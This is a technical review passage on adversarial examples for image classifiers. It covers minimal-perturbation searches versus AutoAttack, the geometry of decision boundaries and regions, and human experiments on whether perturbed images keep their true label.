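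They compared the result with AutoAttack, the standard test for robust models. AutoAttack runs four searches in sequence at one fixed radius: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the scale-free score difference, FAB, and Square, a search that uses no gradients. The table shows the results for the 13 held-out models at 12,000 queries. The last column is the accuracy under AutoAttack minus the accuracy under the new combination, so a positive number means the combination found more label changes.

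| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, combination | At least as good, whole curve | At least as good, standard radius | Accuracy difference, standard radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| l2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

In l0, where AutoAttack has no version to compare, the combination's index was between 98.1% and 99.8% on every held-out model.

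The whole-curve index favours the combination because it measures both methods against the best distances from the pool that supplied the combination, and AutoAttack isn't in that pool. AutoAttack also gives no distances, so the researchers ran it at ten radii per model and drew straight lines between the results. The comparison at the standard radius favours AutoAttack, which searches only at that radius, while the combination is designed for the whole curve.

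Both comparisons support the l2 result. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified at the standard radius, and the combination left 15.5%. At least 48 of the 1,000 images therefore had a label-changing perturbation within that radius that AutoAttack missed. In l-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard radius on most models.

### One radius or the whole curve

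Testing at a fixed radius has advantages. Rony and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it is easier than finding the smallest perturbation, because a simple projection keeps the perturbation within the length limit, whereas no similar operation guarantees a change of label. The search can also stop at the first label change it finds. On the held-out models, AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on the model and norm. If an application sets a specific limit on the perturbation, accuracy at that limit is the relevant measure.

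The ranking of models can change with the radius. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models in l2, one trained against l-infinity perturbations and the other against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together. At the standard radius of 0.5, the first was right on 70.3% of images and the second on 58.9%. At larger radii the order reversed, and the second model had a slightly larger area under its accuracy curve. In l-infinity, they found only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the standard radius, so such reversals are less common there.

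The choice of norm can affect the ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest area in l-infinity, the norm it was trained on, ranked 16th out of 20 in l2.

One run of a minimum-distance search gives an estimate for every radius, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each one, so the comparison of computing time also depends on how many radii are tested. A search dedicated to the standard radius may still give a tighter estimate there, as the l-infinity results show, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

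Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. More queries can only lower a measured curve. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, they argue, the new model is less robust and needs no further testing. This holds for the measured curves. But the established model's curve is also an upper estimate, and a better search might lower it below the new model's, so the conclusion about true robustness is only as reliable as the search on the established model.

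### When every search misses the same boundary

An index of 99% means a search comes close to the best distances in its pool. The index doesn't show whether every method in the pool missed a closer point where the label changes. Pintor and colleagues warn that most searches are small variations of one technique and therefore tend to fail together. They cite the example of Ensemble Diversity, a defence against which all the projected-gradient searches failed in similar ways.

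This can happen in the small ReLU network from the previous section. From (0.6, 0.3), DeepFool's first step leads to (0.35, 0.05), where both hidden units are off and the gradient is zero, so its next step would require dividing by zero. FMN and FAB also need a nonzero gradient there. In a penalty method, only the length term remains, which leads back towards the start. All of these methods would report no label change, although the boundary is 0.495 away in l2, at (0.25, 0.65).

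Starting DeepFool from (0.5, 0.5) instead, where both units are on, solves the problem here. It reaches the boundary in one step at (0.3, 0.7), which is 0.5 away from the original input. Random sampling also works, since about 18% of the points in the box have the other label. In a network with thousands of inputs, random points are much less likely to help.

Gradients can also be uninformative because of the loss, since the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes when a network is very confident. Croce and Hein prove that FAB gives the same result if all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount, so it avoids this problem. This invariance doesn't help when the scores themselves are flat, or when a defence includes a step that has no derivative, such as rounding.

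Such failures have repeatedly made networks look robust. Brendel and colleagues write that almost all published defences later proved ineffective, and that they had seemed to work because standard searches failed to find the closest label changes. One MNIST defence had a reported accuracy of 99.06% when up to 112 pixels could change, but other researchers later measured 3.6%. The accuracy of a defence for reduced-size ImageNet photographs fell from a reported 27.9% to 0.6%.

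Matyasko and Chau note that gradient searches should almost always be more precise than searches without gradients. If a gradient-free search finds closer label changes, that suggests the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack includes one gradient-free search, but the pool of searches used by Scionis and colleagues has none, and they acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or use non-differentiable components. Their framework needs only a distance for each image, so it could include gradient-free searches.

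Adding more methods can tighten the upper bound but can't show how far it is from the true distance. On the small networks where exact solvers finished, the shortest distance found by several searches was on average only 2% to 5% longer than the true distance. No comparable check exists for the 30 models of 2026.

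## Measuring the output surfaces around real inputs

A search for the smallest perturbation finds one point on the decision boundary, which reveals little about the surfaces around it. Researchers have also measured how the boundary curves near images, how the scores change along chosen directions, and how far each decision region extends. These measurements help test explanations of why the nearest boundary is usually so close to the image.

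### Explanations that can hold together

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) summarises two well-known explanations for why small perturbations can change a label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that class scores are nearly linear over long distances, so small changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in a score. Tanay and Griffin attribute the effect to a small angle between the boundary and the data. For example, suppose that x2 is 0 in every real input, and that x1 is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The sign of x1 + 10·x2 labels every real input correctly, but its boundary is only about 0.1 from each input, whereas the boundary for the sign of x1 alone is 1 away.

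Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks rely on features that predict labels well but mean nothing to people. This explanation and the other two can all be true at once. Suppose x1 averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while x2 averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are Gaussian and independent, x1 alone gives the right label 84% of the time and x2 alone 97.7%. The best classifier, the sign of x1 + 40·x2, is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 from a typical input. It fits all three explanations because its score is linear, its boundary is tilted, and it relies mainly on a faint feature.

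### Whether each region is in one piece

The boundary could also be close to every image if each class occupied many small, scattered pockets. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for such pockets in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Their algorithm first tries the straight line between two inputs with the same label. If the label changes anywhere along the line, the algorithm moves the line's midpoint to a nearby input with the right label, then repeats the process on each half.

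One endpoint was always a validation image. The other was a second validation image, an image from another class perturbed to get the same label, or random noise perturbed to get that label. The algorithm found a path for all 1,000 pairs of each kind. This is strong evidence against isolated pockets, although the algorithm checks only sampled points along each path.

The regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in a 12-layer network that classifies images as ships or planes with 84% accuracy. The straight line between two correctly labelled test ships stayed in the ship region for 89% of pairs, and paths through other ships connected the remaining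 pairs. They call the region star-shaped, but these paths don't establish that, because a star-shaped region must have a single point connected to every other point by a straight line within the region.

A connected region can still have a hole, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and trying to fill the loop with a surface that keeps the label. Their method divides the surface into patches and moves wrongly labelled corners back into the region. It stops subdividing a patch when the patch passes a check on a grid of points, or when its corners are correctly labelled and differ by at most half a brightness level per pixel (as a root mean square). They filled all 6,000 loops they tried on six ImageNet networks, including two vision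 transformers. Between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops, depending on the network, needed no subdivision.

The researchers also ran the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a level or less. The surfaces could therefore cross thin regions of other classes, because the median minimal perturbation that SuperDeepFool found for an ImageNet network, 0.09 in l2, is about 0.06 of a brightness level per pixel. When the researchers checked two surfaces more densely, they found the wrong label at six of 8,450 points, all in patches that the method had accepted because they were small.

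Training seems to make the regions simpler. On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. They had to shift the random networks' scores first, because such networks give almost every image the same label. The method reached its subdivision limit on the remaining 643 loops, so they may or may not surround holes.

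### What a slice can hide

Pictures of decision regions usually show a two-dimensional slice of the input space. In a random slice through an image, the boundary looks much farther away than it is, for the same reason that random noise rarely reaches it. A flat boundary at distance d is typically about d√(n/2) away within the slice, which is 39 times the true distance for a CIFAR-10 image and 274 times for a 224-by-224 colour image. A slice that contains the minimal perturbation shows the true distance, but it can make the boundary look equally close in every direction.

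A slice can also make a connected region look disconnected. Fawzi and colleagues show a slice where the straight line between two images with the same label crosses four other regions, although a path outside the slice joins the images without leaving their region. A slice can fail to show a real hole, too. If a thin tunnel of another class runs through a three-dimensional region, a slice alongside the tunnel shows no gap, even though any surface bounded by a loop around the tunnel must cross it.

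A boundary point found by a search can be just as unrepresentative. The nearest point shows the boundary only where it comes closest to the input, and a search may return a different point. The previous section showed that DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18 were far from perpendicular to the boundary. Jetley and colleagues measured curvature at points that DeepFool had found, so their measurements may not describe the nearest points.

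### How the boundary curves

At any boundary point, the surface can bend by a different amount in each direction. Fawzi and colleagues measured this near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks, LeNet and Network in Network. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. (The exact curvature of a ReLU network is zero or undefined everywhere, so Jetley and colleagues point out that such measurements really describe a smooth approximation.)

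The boundary curves along many of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions near 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near unseen images. They then measured how much of various vectors lay in the space spanned by the 200 main shared directions. A value of 1 means that the whole vector lies in this space.

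| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for noise matches chance, since √(200/3072) is 0.255. Squaring each value gives the share of squared length that lies in the 200 directions. These directions make up 6.5% of the dimensions, but they contain 41% and 36% of the squared length of the DeepFool perturbations and only about 1% of the squared length of the differences between images. The perturbations therefore favour directions in which real images differ very little, as the tilt explanation predicts. Faint but useful features, like x2 in the earlier example, would produce the same pattern.

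A nearly flat boundary doesn't establish that a classifier's scores are linear, because any function of w·x has flat boundaries, however sharply its value bends between them. Linear scores don't guarantee that the boundary is close to the inputs, either. In the linear digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, that distance varied considerably with weight decay. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the boundary of a system combining a classifier with a diffusion model deviates slightly from flat at the scale of standard attacks, and suggests that attacks exploit this deviation.

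The average curvature also usually has one sign when measured from an original image and the opposite sign when measured from a minimally perturbed one, which lies on the other side of the same boundary. Fawzi and colleagues used the sign to detect perturbed images, with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, although detection became less accurate as the perturbations grew. They describe the average as negative for original images, but in their table it is positive for 97% of them on LeNet. Subtracting the two class scores in the opposite order would explain the discrepancy.

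### Scores along chosen directions

Jetley and colleagues plotted class scores while moving images along the most curved directions. The scores were usually roughly symmetric around zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, adding or subtracting the same faint pattern made the network classify birds as frogs. Each score's curve had nearly the same shape for every image, and the rest of the image mostly shifted it up or down. Along the flattest directions, the scores hardly changed.

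A linear score would rise on one side and fall on the other, so these curves are not linear. But the researchers chose the most curved directions, so the curves are limited evidence about the direction of a minimal perturbation. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested the linear approximation more directly. The boundary along the first-order direction was on average 1.06 times as far from the input as the closest boundary point they could find. If the boundary were flat, this would mean the direction was off by about 19 degrees.

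The first-order estimate of the distance was much less accurate. It was about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes less than a twentieth for images farther away. For this small network, a linear approximation predicted fairly well where the boundary lay, but not how quickly the outputs changed on the way. The network had a smooth activation function and only 200 inputs, so the result may not hold for large ReLU networks.

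Jetley and colleagues then tested whether the sensitive directions help with classification. They kept only each image's components in a chosen set of directions and measured the network's accuracy on the result. A relatively small number of highly curved directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved far less. When they restricted DeepFool to various sets of directions, it found short perturbations only in those that the network also needed for classification.

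Training and test accuracy were nearly identical along the most sensitive directions and differed mainly when the researchers added less sensitive ones. This is evidence against the version of the tilt explanation in which overfitting causes the tilt, because overfitted directions would help classify the training images but not new ones. The result is still consistent with a tilt towards faint features that do predict the label.

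The researchers also tested a defence that discards fine detail by shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again. This lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. DeepFool perturbations designed for the original network then changed only 41.65% of the labels, but making them ten times longer raised this to 88.30%. Their length was still only about 1.5% of the image's. The researchers conclude that suppressing some sensitive directions makes the network more robust but less accurate, and leaves it vulnerable along the others.

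### Distances within chosen directions

A stronger test is to change the features in the data and see whether the boundary moves. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) did this, measuring the shortest perturbation DeepFool could find within a chosen set of directions. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified all the test points correctly.

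| Directions allowed | Median distance |
|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 |
| Three random directions from the whole space | 27.90 |

If the boundary were flat, the first two medians would imply a tilt of about 11 degrees, which shortens the overall distance by only 2%. Tilt towards useless directions therefore explains little when the data contain one clear feature. The last row shows that random directions are a poor test, because each set contains a small part of the informative direction, which hides the contrast between useful and useless directions.

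For images, the researchers used the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. In an MNIST network and several ImageNet networks, the boundary was much closer along coarse patterns than along fine ones. In CIFAR-10 networks, the distances were more even. The researchers then swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks. For MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was now closer along the fine patterns, though the distances were not exactly reversed. Where the boundary is close therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

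They also removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had its boundary much farther away along fine patterns, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about three percentage points lower. A network trained on the original images correctly classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones, so it had relied heavily on fine detail. Training that network on filtered images for a few epochs (passes through the training data) also moved its boundary farther away along those patterns.

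These interventions are the best evidence for the feature explanation because they show that the boundary is close to inputs along patterns that help predict the training labels, and moves away when those patterns are removed. They don't show that the patterns are meaningless to people. On ImageNet, the boundary is closest along coarse patterns, so invisible fine detail can't be the whole cause.

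Another artificial dataset shows that training can produce a boundary close to the data even when a more distant one is available. The two classes alternated every 10 units along one direction, so boundaries between neighbouring groups could have stayed about 5 units from every point. A much smaller gap separated the classes along a second direction. Once the parameter that set this gap exceeded 0.5, the network switched abruptly to a flat boundary through the gap, far closer to the points than necessary. This supports a modified linearity explanation, in which training tends to produce a simple boundary even when a more complex one would be farther from the points.

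### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured distances to the decision boundary after every epoch. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used DeepFool with the l2 and l-infinity norms. For the Fashion-MNIST network they describe in most detail, they averaged the distances over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

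The average distance to the boundary was very small before training, jumped during the first epoch and then declined, even late in training when the error rates were already low. Training and test images had almost the same distances. Wrongly classified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. With adversarial training, the average stayed relatively high.

Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting causes the fall in distance, because the distance was already falling while the test error was still improving. They also reject a lack of capacity as the cause, since networks with the same architecture kept larger distances under adversarial training. That argument is convincing only if those networks were as accurate. Learning faint features would explain why accuracy rises as distance falls. In the earlier example, adding x2 raises accuracy from 84% to 98.7% and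 reduces the distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.125. But the study didn't measure which features the networks used, and a growing tilt would produce the same measurements. The amount by which DeepFool overestimates the distance may also change during training.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased distances to the decision boundary most along fine patterns, even though the perturbations it used were mostly coarse. Small changes to the training data can therefore move the boundary in directions perpendicular to those changes. The researchers also took an already trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it a little further on perturbed versions of 100 training images, with their original labels. The boundary moved far away from those images in the direction of the perturbations, but changed much less around other images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

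### How much boundary and how much region

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much decision boundary lies near training images, rather than how far away it is. A boundary in n dimensions has an (n − 1)-dimensional area, which they call its volume. For small ε, the region within ε of a smooth boundary has an n-dimensional volume of about 2ε times this area. To estimate the area, they drew 100,000 random points near training images and counted how many crossed the boundary after a single gradient step of size ε. The count is too low if the step misses a nearby crossing.

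They applied the method to small networks while varying dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume near training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume around boundary points between images of different classes generally increased with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. These results concern the complexity of the boundary and can't distinguish between explanations for why it lies close to the images, because a single flat boundary can pass very near every image and still have a small area.

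Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation, that each class's region fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it. They started from random noise and changed it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then measured how evenly the resulting inputs spread over the available directions, using the participation ratio

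(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and n if it is equal in all of them. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower values were more robust and had regions farther from other inputs.

The high ratio is partly a result of the method. The samples begin as uniform noise, which already has a ratio close to 3,072, so a short search leaves the ratio high. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the ratio was the same for a meaningless string of letters as for real descriptions. High dimension also leaves most of the closeness unexplained. In the paper's simplified model, which treats the region as a random ellipsoid, filling all 3,072 dimensions reduces the typical distance only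 from about 22 to 7, while SuperDeepFool found a median distance of 0.09 for a CIFAR-10 network.

### Changing only the resolution

The DeepFool distances from 2015 came from datasets that differed in more than resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, isolated the effect of resolution by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several sizes. Across several architectures, including some designed for robustness, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Reaching a chosen label took only slightly more distortion than reaching any wrong label, and this gap also narrowed as resolution rose.

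Theorems based on concentration of measure predict such a trend, but they generally require the images to be spread more evenly through the input space than these are. The researchers found that each class occupies a share of that space that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. They leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the networks' architecture. Linear scores would produce it, because small changes add up over more pixels, but tilted boundaries and faint features could also produce it.

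The size of the trend depends on how we measure distortion. The paper's theory uses the mean squared change per pixel, which would fall by a factor of 49 from 32-by-32 to 224-by-224 images even if the Euclidean distance to the boundary stayed the same. The boundary is closer in Euclidean distance only if the mean falls by more than that.

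## Does the smallest change leave the true label alone?

A change in the classifier's label is an error only if the input's true label stays the same. For photographs and networks with ordinary training, this is rarely in doubt, because the smallest change that alters the label is usually far too faint to see. But adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, so the smallest change that crosses it becomes larger, and at some size it can turn the picture into one of something else. Finding that size requires experiments with people.

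### What people see in perturbed images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people perturbed photographs for less than a tenth of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues mostly let people look at the images for as long as they liked. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared perturbations computed from ordinary networks with those from adversarially trained ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had people label the images that fooled the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of its time. In the table, "levels" means the largest change to any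 pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Study | People | Viewing time | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 levels (40 in one test) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, main experiments | 389 to 396 in each | unlimited | 2 to 16 levels |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 milliseconds | l2 length, mainly up to 30 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 3 | unlimited | up to 8 levels |

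Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation from ten networks at once, after blurring the input as the eye blurs the edges of its view. People then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation pointed towards the other label than when the same perturbation was turned upside down, which keeps its size but destroys its effect on networks. This held for 61 of 91 combinations of person and label pair. In another test, both labels were wrong (an aeroplane might be perturbed towards "dog", for example), and people chose the targeted label more than half the time. The researchers judged that the images still showed their original class to anyone with time to look, so the experiment is evidence that hurried people make some of the same mistakes as networks, not that the true label had changed.

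The first experiment of Veerabadran and colleagues has the same group sizes as the earlier study and probably reports the same data rather than replicating the result. Their later experiments are new. People saw two nearly identical copies of one photograph side by side and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. In one design, the researchers perturbed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked about both labels. With changes of only two levels, people picked the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when naming single images, even at 16 levels. Perturbations of this size slightly shift people's judgement without changing the label.

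Forced choices like these can exaggerate how much people and networks agree, because people have to pick an answer. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

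Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects. They used nine animal categories and perturbations with an l2 length of 30, which is about 20 levels per entry in images of this size. Two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 don't affect what people see. Perturbations computed from an ordinary network also had little effect, but with those computed from an adversarially trained network, people chose a different category about 90% of the time. Perturbations aimed at a particular category produced that answer 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

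So for people too, a perturbation's direction matters more than its length, and the directions that affect them are close to those that affect robust networks. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a second robust network of the same kind. If this ratio holds more widely, a robust network's boundary can't be pushed much further out before the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label also changes the true label.

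### When a benchmark counts a changed picture as an error

On CIFAR-10, some standard tests may already allow changes large enough to alter the true label. The best classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues kept the right label on 73.71% of 10,000 test images when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the 2,629 perturbed images that the classifier got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if two of these four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. For 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same label as the classifier, even though the test counted that label as wrong.

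If people could correctly label all the perturbed images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers' extrapolation from many training runs also levels off near 90%, which suggests that 100% accuracy isn't a realistic target at this radius.

The human estimate is rough because it rests on three raters from the research team. The figures also imply that these raters misread more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before any perturbation, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. AutoAttack doesn't search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and such a perturbation might have left more of the images recognisable.

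In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested images much farther from the photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but matched the four classifiers' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

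The method forces the four percentages to average about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches a person's choice on each picture. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones. Adversarial training here constrains the label only within about four levels of the training images, so it does not directly determine where the boundary should lie farther away.

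### Changes that alter the true label but not the network's answer

A classifier can also be too stable. Suppose that the true label near the toy input (0.6, 0.3) is A when x2 is below 0.4 and B when it is above. Raising x2 to 0.45 makes B the true label, but the toy classifier still outputs A. This change has length 0.15, less than the boundary distance of 0.212. The minimal perturbation leads to the tie at (0.45, 0.45), and just beyond it the classifier outputs B, which is correct. Looking only for the smallest change in the classifier's output therefore misses the closer error.

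Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such mistakes in MNIST classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each test digit, their algorithm found the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then copied only some parts of the difference into the original, to keep the number of changed pixels low. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

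| Method | Limit on the change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | l0, median of 25 pixels in successful cases | 55% |
| Algorithm | l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | l-infinity, 0.3 | 26% |
| Algorithm | l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | l-infinity, 0.4 | 88% |

The researchers then gave several networks the digits that people had relabelled. On the l0 changes, a network with no defence matched people's new label 80% of the time, while five robust networks matched it 27% to 58% of the time. The method makes the changes without using any network, so it doesn't favour one over another.

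One of the networks provably keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits that the algorithm changed within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but at this radius it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even where it ought to change. A robustness curve has the same problem, because it can count a wrong answer as a success once the change is large enough to alter the true label.

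Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal that a classifier is too stable. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the collection may contain no image that such a classifier mislabels as a result. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. One feature, x1, is always 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. In the collected data a second feature, x2, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x1. A classifier that uses only x2 is almost always right on this data, and no l-infinity change below 1 alters its answer. But a change of just over 1/2 to x1 is enough to change the true label. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image may be a feature like x2, because it helps to identify an 8 but doesn't define one.

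Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made the networks agree with people more often. The networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the network with no defence.

### What a norm leaves out

These failures arise because a norm measures the change in pixel values, which can differ greatly from the change people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its label under every change of that length must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image.

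A large change can also leave the true label alone. If a white vertical stroke on a black background is 20 pixels high and two pixels wide, moving it one pixel to the right turns one column of 20 pixels black and another white. The l0 size of this change is 40, the l2 length is 6.3 and the l-infinity size is 1, the largest possible. Most people wouldn't notice the shift, but in l0 it is larger than the typical change that turned one digit into another in the experiment above.

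Changes under the same limit can differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on image-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 16 levels. Ten people each saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. If the attacks had been equally visible, people would have picked about 50% of the images from each. They picked 84% from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

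Several measures are meant to match human vision more closely. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared change when brightness runs from 0 to 1. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (2025) cites a threshold of 40 decibels, above which people supposedly notice no difference. This corresponds to a root mean square change of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. But PSNR is only the l2 length on another scale, adjusted for the number of pixels, so it can't be used to distinguish the pineapple from the noise.

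The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches of the two images. If the patches have means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance v₁₂, their similarity is

(2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2v₁₂ + k₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants. The value is 1 for identical patches. It distinguishes a change of pattern from a change of brightness, but a shift can still defeat it. If a patch has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it by one pixel swaps the colours. The covariance becomes the negative of the variance, and the similarity falls to about −1, the lowest possible value.

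Learned perceptual distances compare the two images' activations inside a trained network instead of their pixels. These distances can stay small when an image shifts slightly, but the activations may differ greatly between images that people can't tell apart.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure perfectly aligned with the true labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Alignment is a strict requirement, since every cat must be closer to every other cat than to any dog. A measure that works only for small changes to one image might be easier to find, and would be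 enough for many tests.

Another approach is to set no limit on the change and ask people whether the result looks genuine. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Three recolour images, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The 346 participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). In the tests of the recolouring attacks, real images scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on average and altered ones between −1.7 and −1.1. The diffusion attacks also failed to produce images that passed as real. These ratings measure whether people notice a change, not whether the label is still right, since a lizard in an odd colour may look modified but is still a lizard.

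### Size and error for other kinds of data

For physical measurements, a natural unit is the uncertainty of the instrument. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, developed a search for networks that classify events in particle detectors, such as neutrinos in the IceCube observatory at the South Pole. It measures a change from x to x′ by

η = (1/N)·Σ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/σᵢ)²,

where N is the number of measurements and σᵢ is the uncertainty of the i-th. The search minimises η + β(p − q)², where p is the network's probability for the original class at x′, q is the desired probability, usually 0, and β is a weight. This is a penalty form like that of Szegedy and colleagues, with a different measure of size.

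Weighting by uncertainty can change which class is nearest, just as changing the norm can. Suppose the toy input (0.6, 0.3) consists of two measurements with uncertainties σᵢ of 0.3 and 0.05. The distance to a flat boundary is then the lead divided by √(Σwᵢ²σᵢ²), where the wᵢ are the weights of the lead. The distance is 0.99 for B and 0.83 for C, so C replaces B as the nearest class. The smallest change is about (−0.248, −0.003), almost all of it in the less precise measurement.

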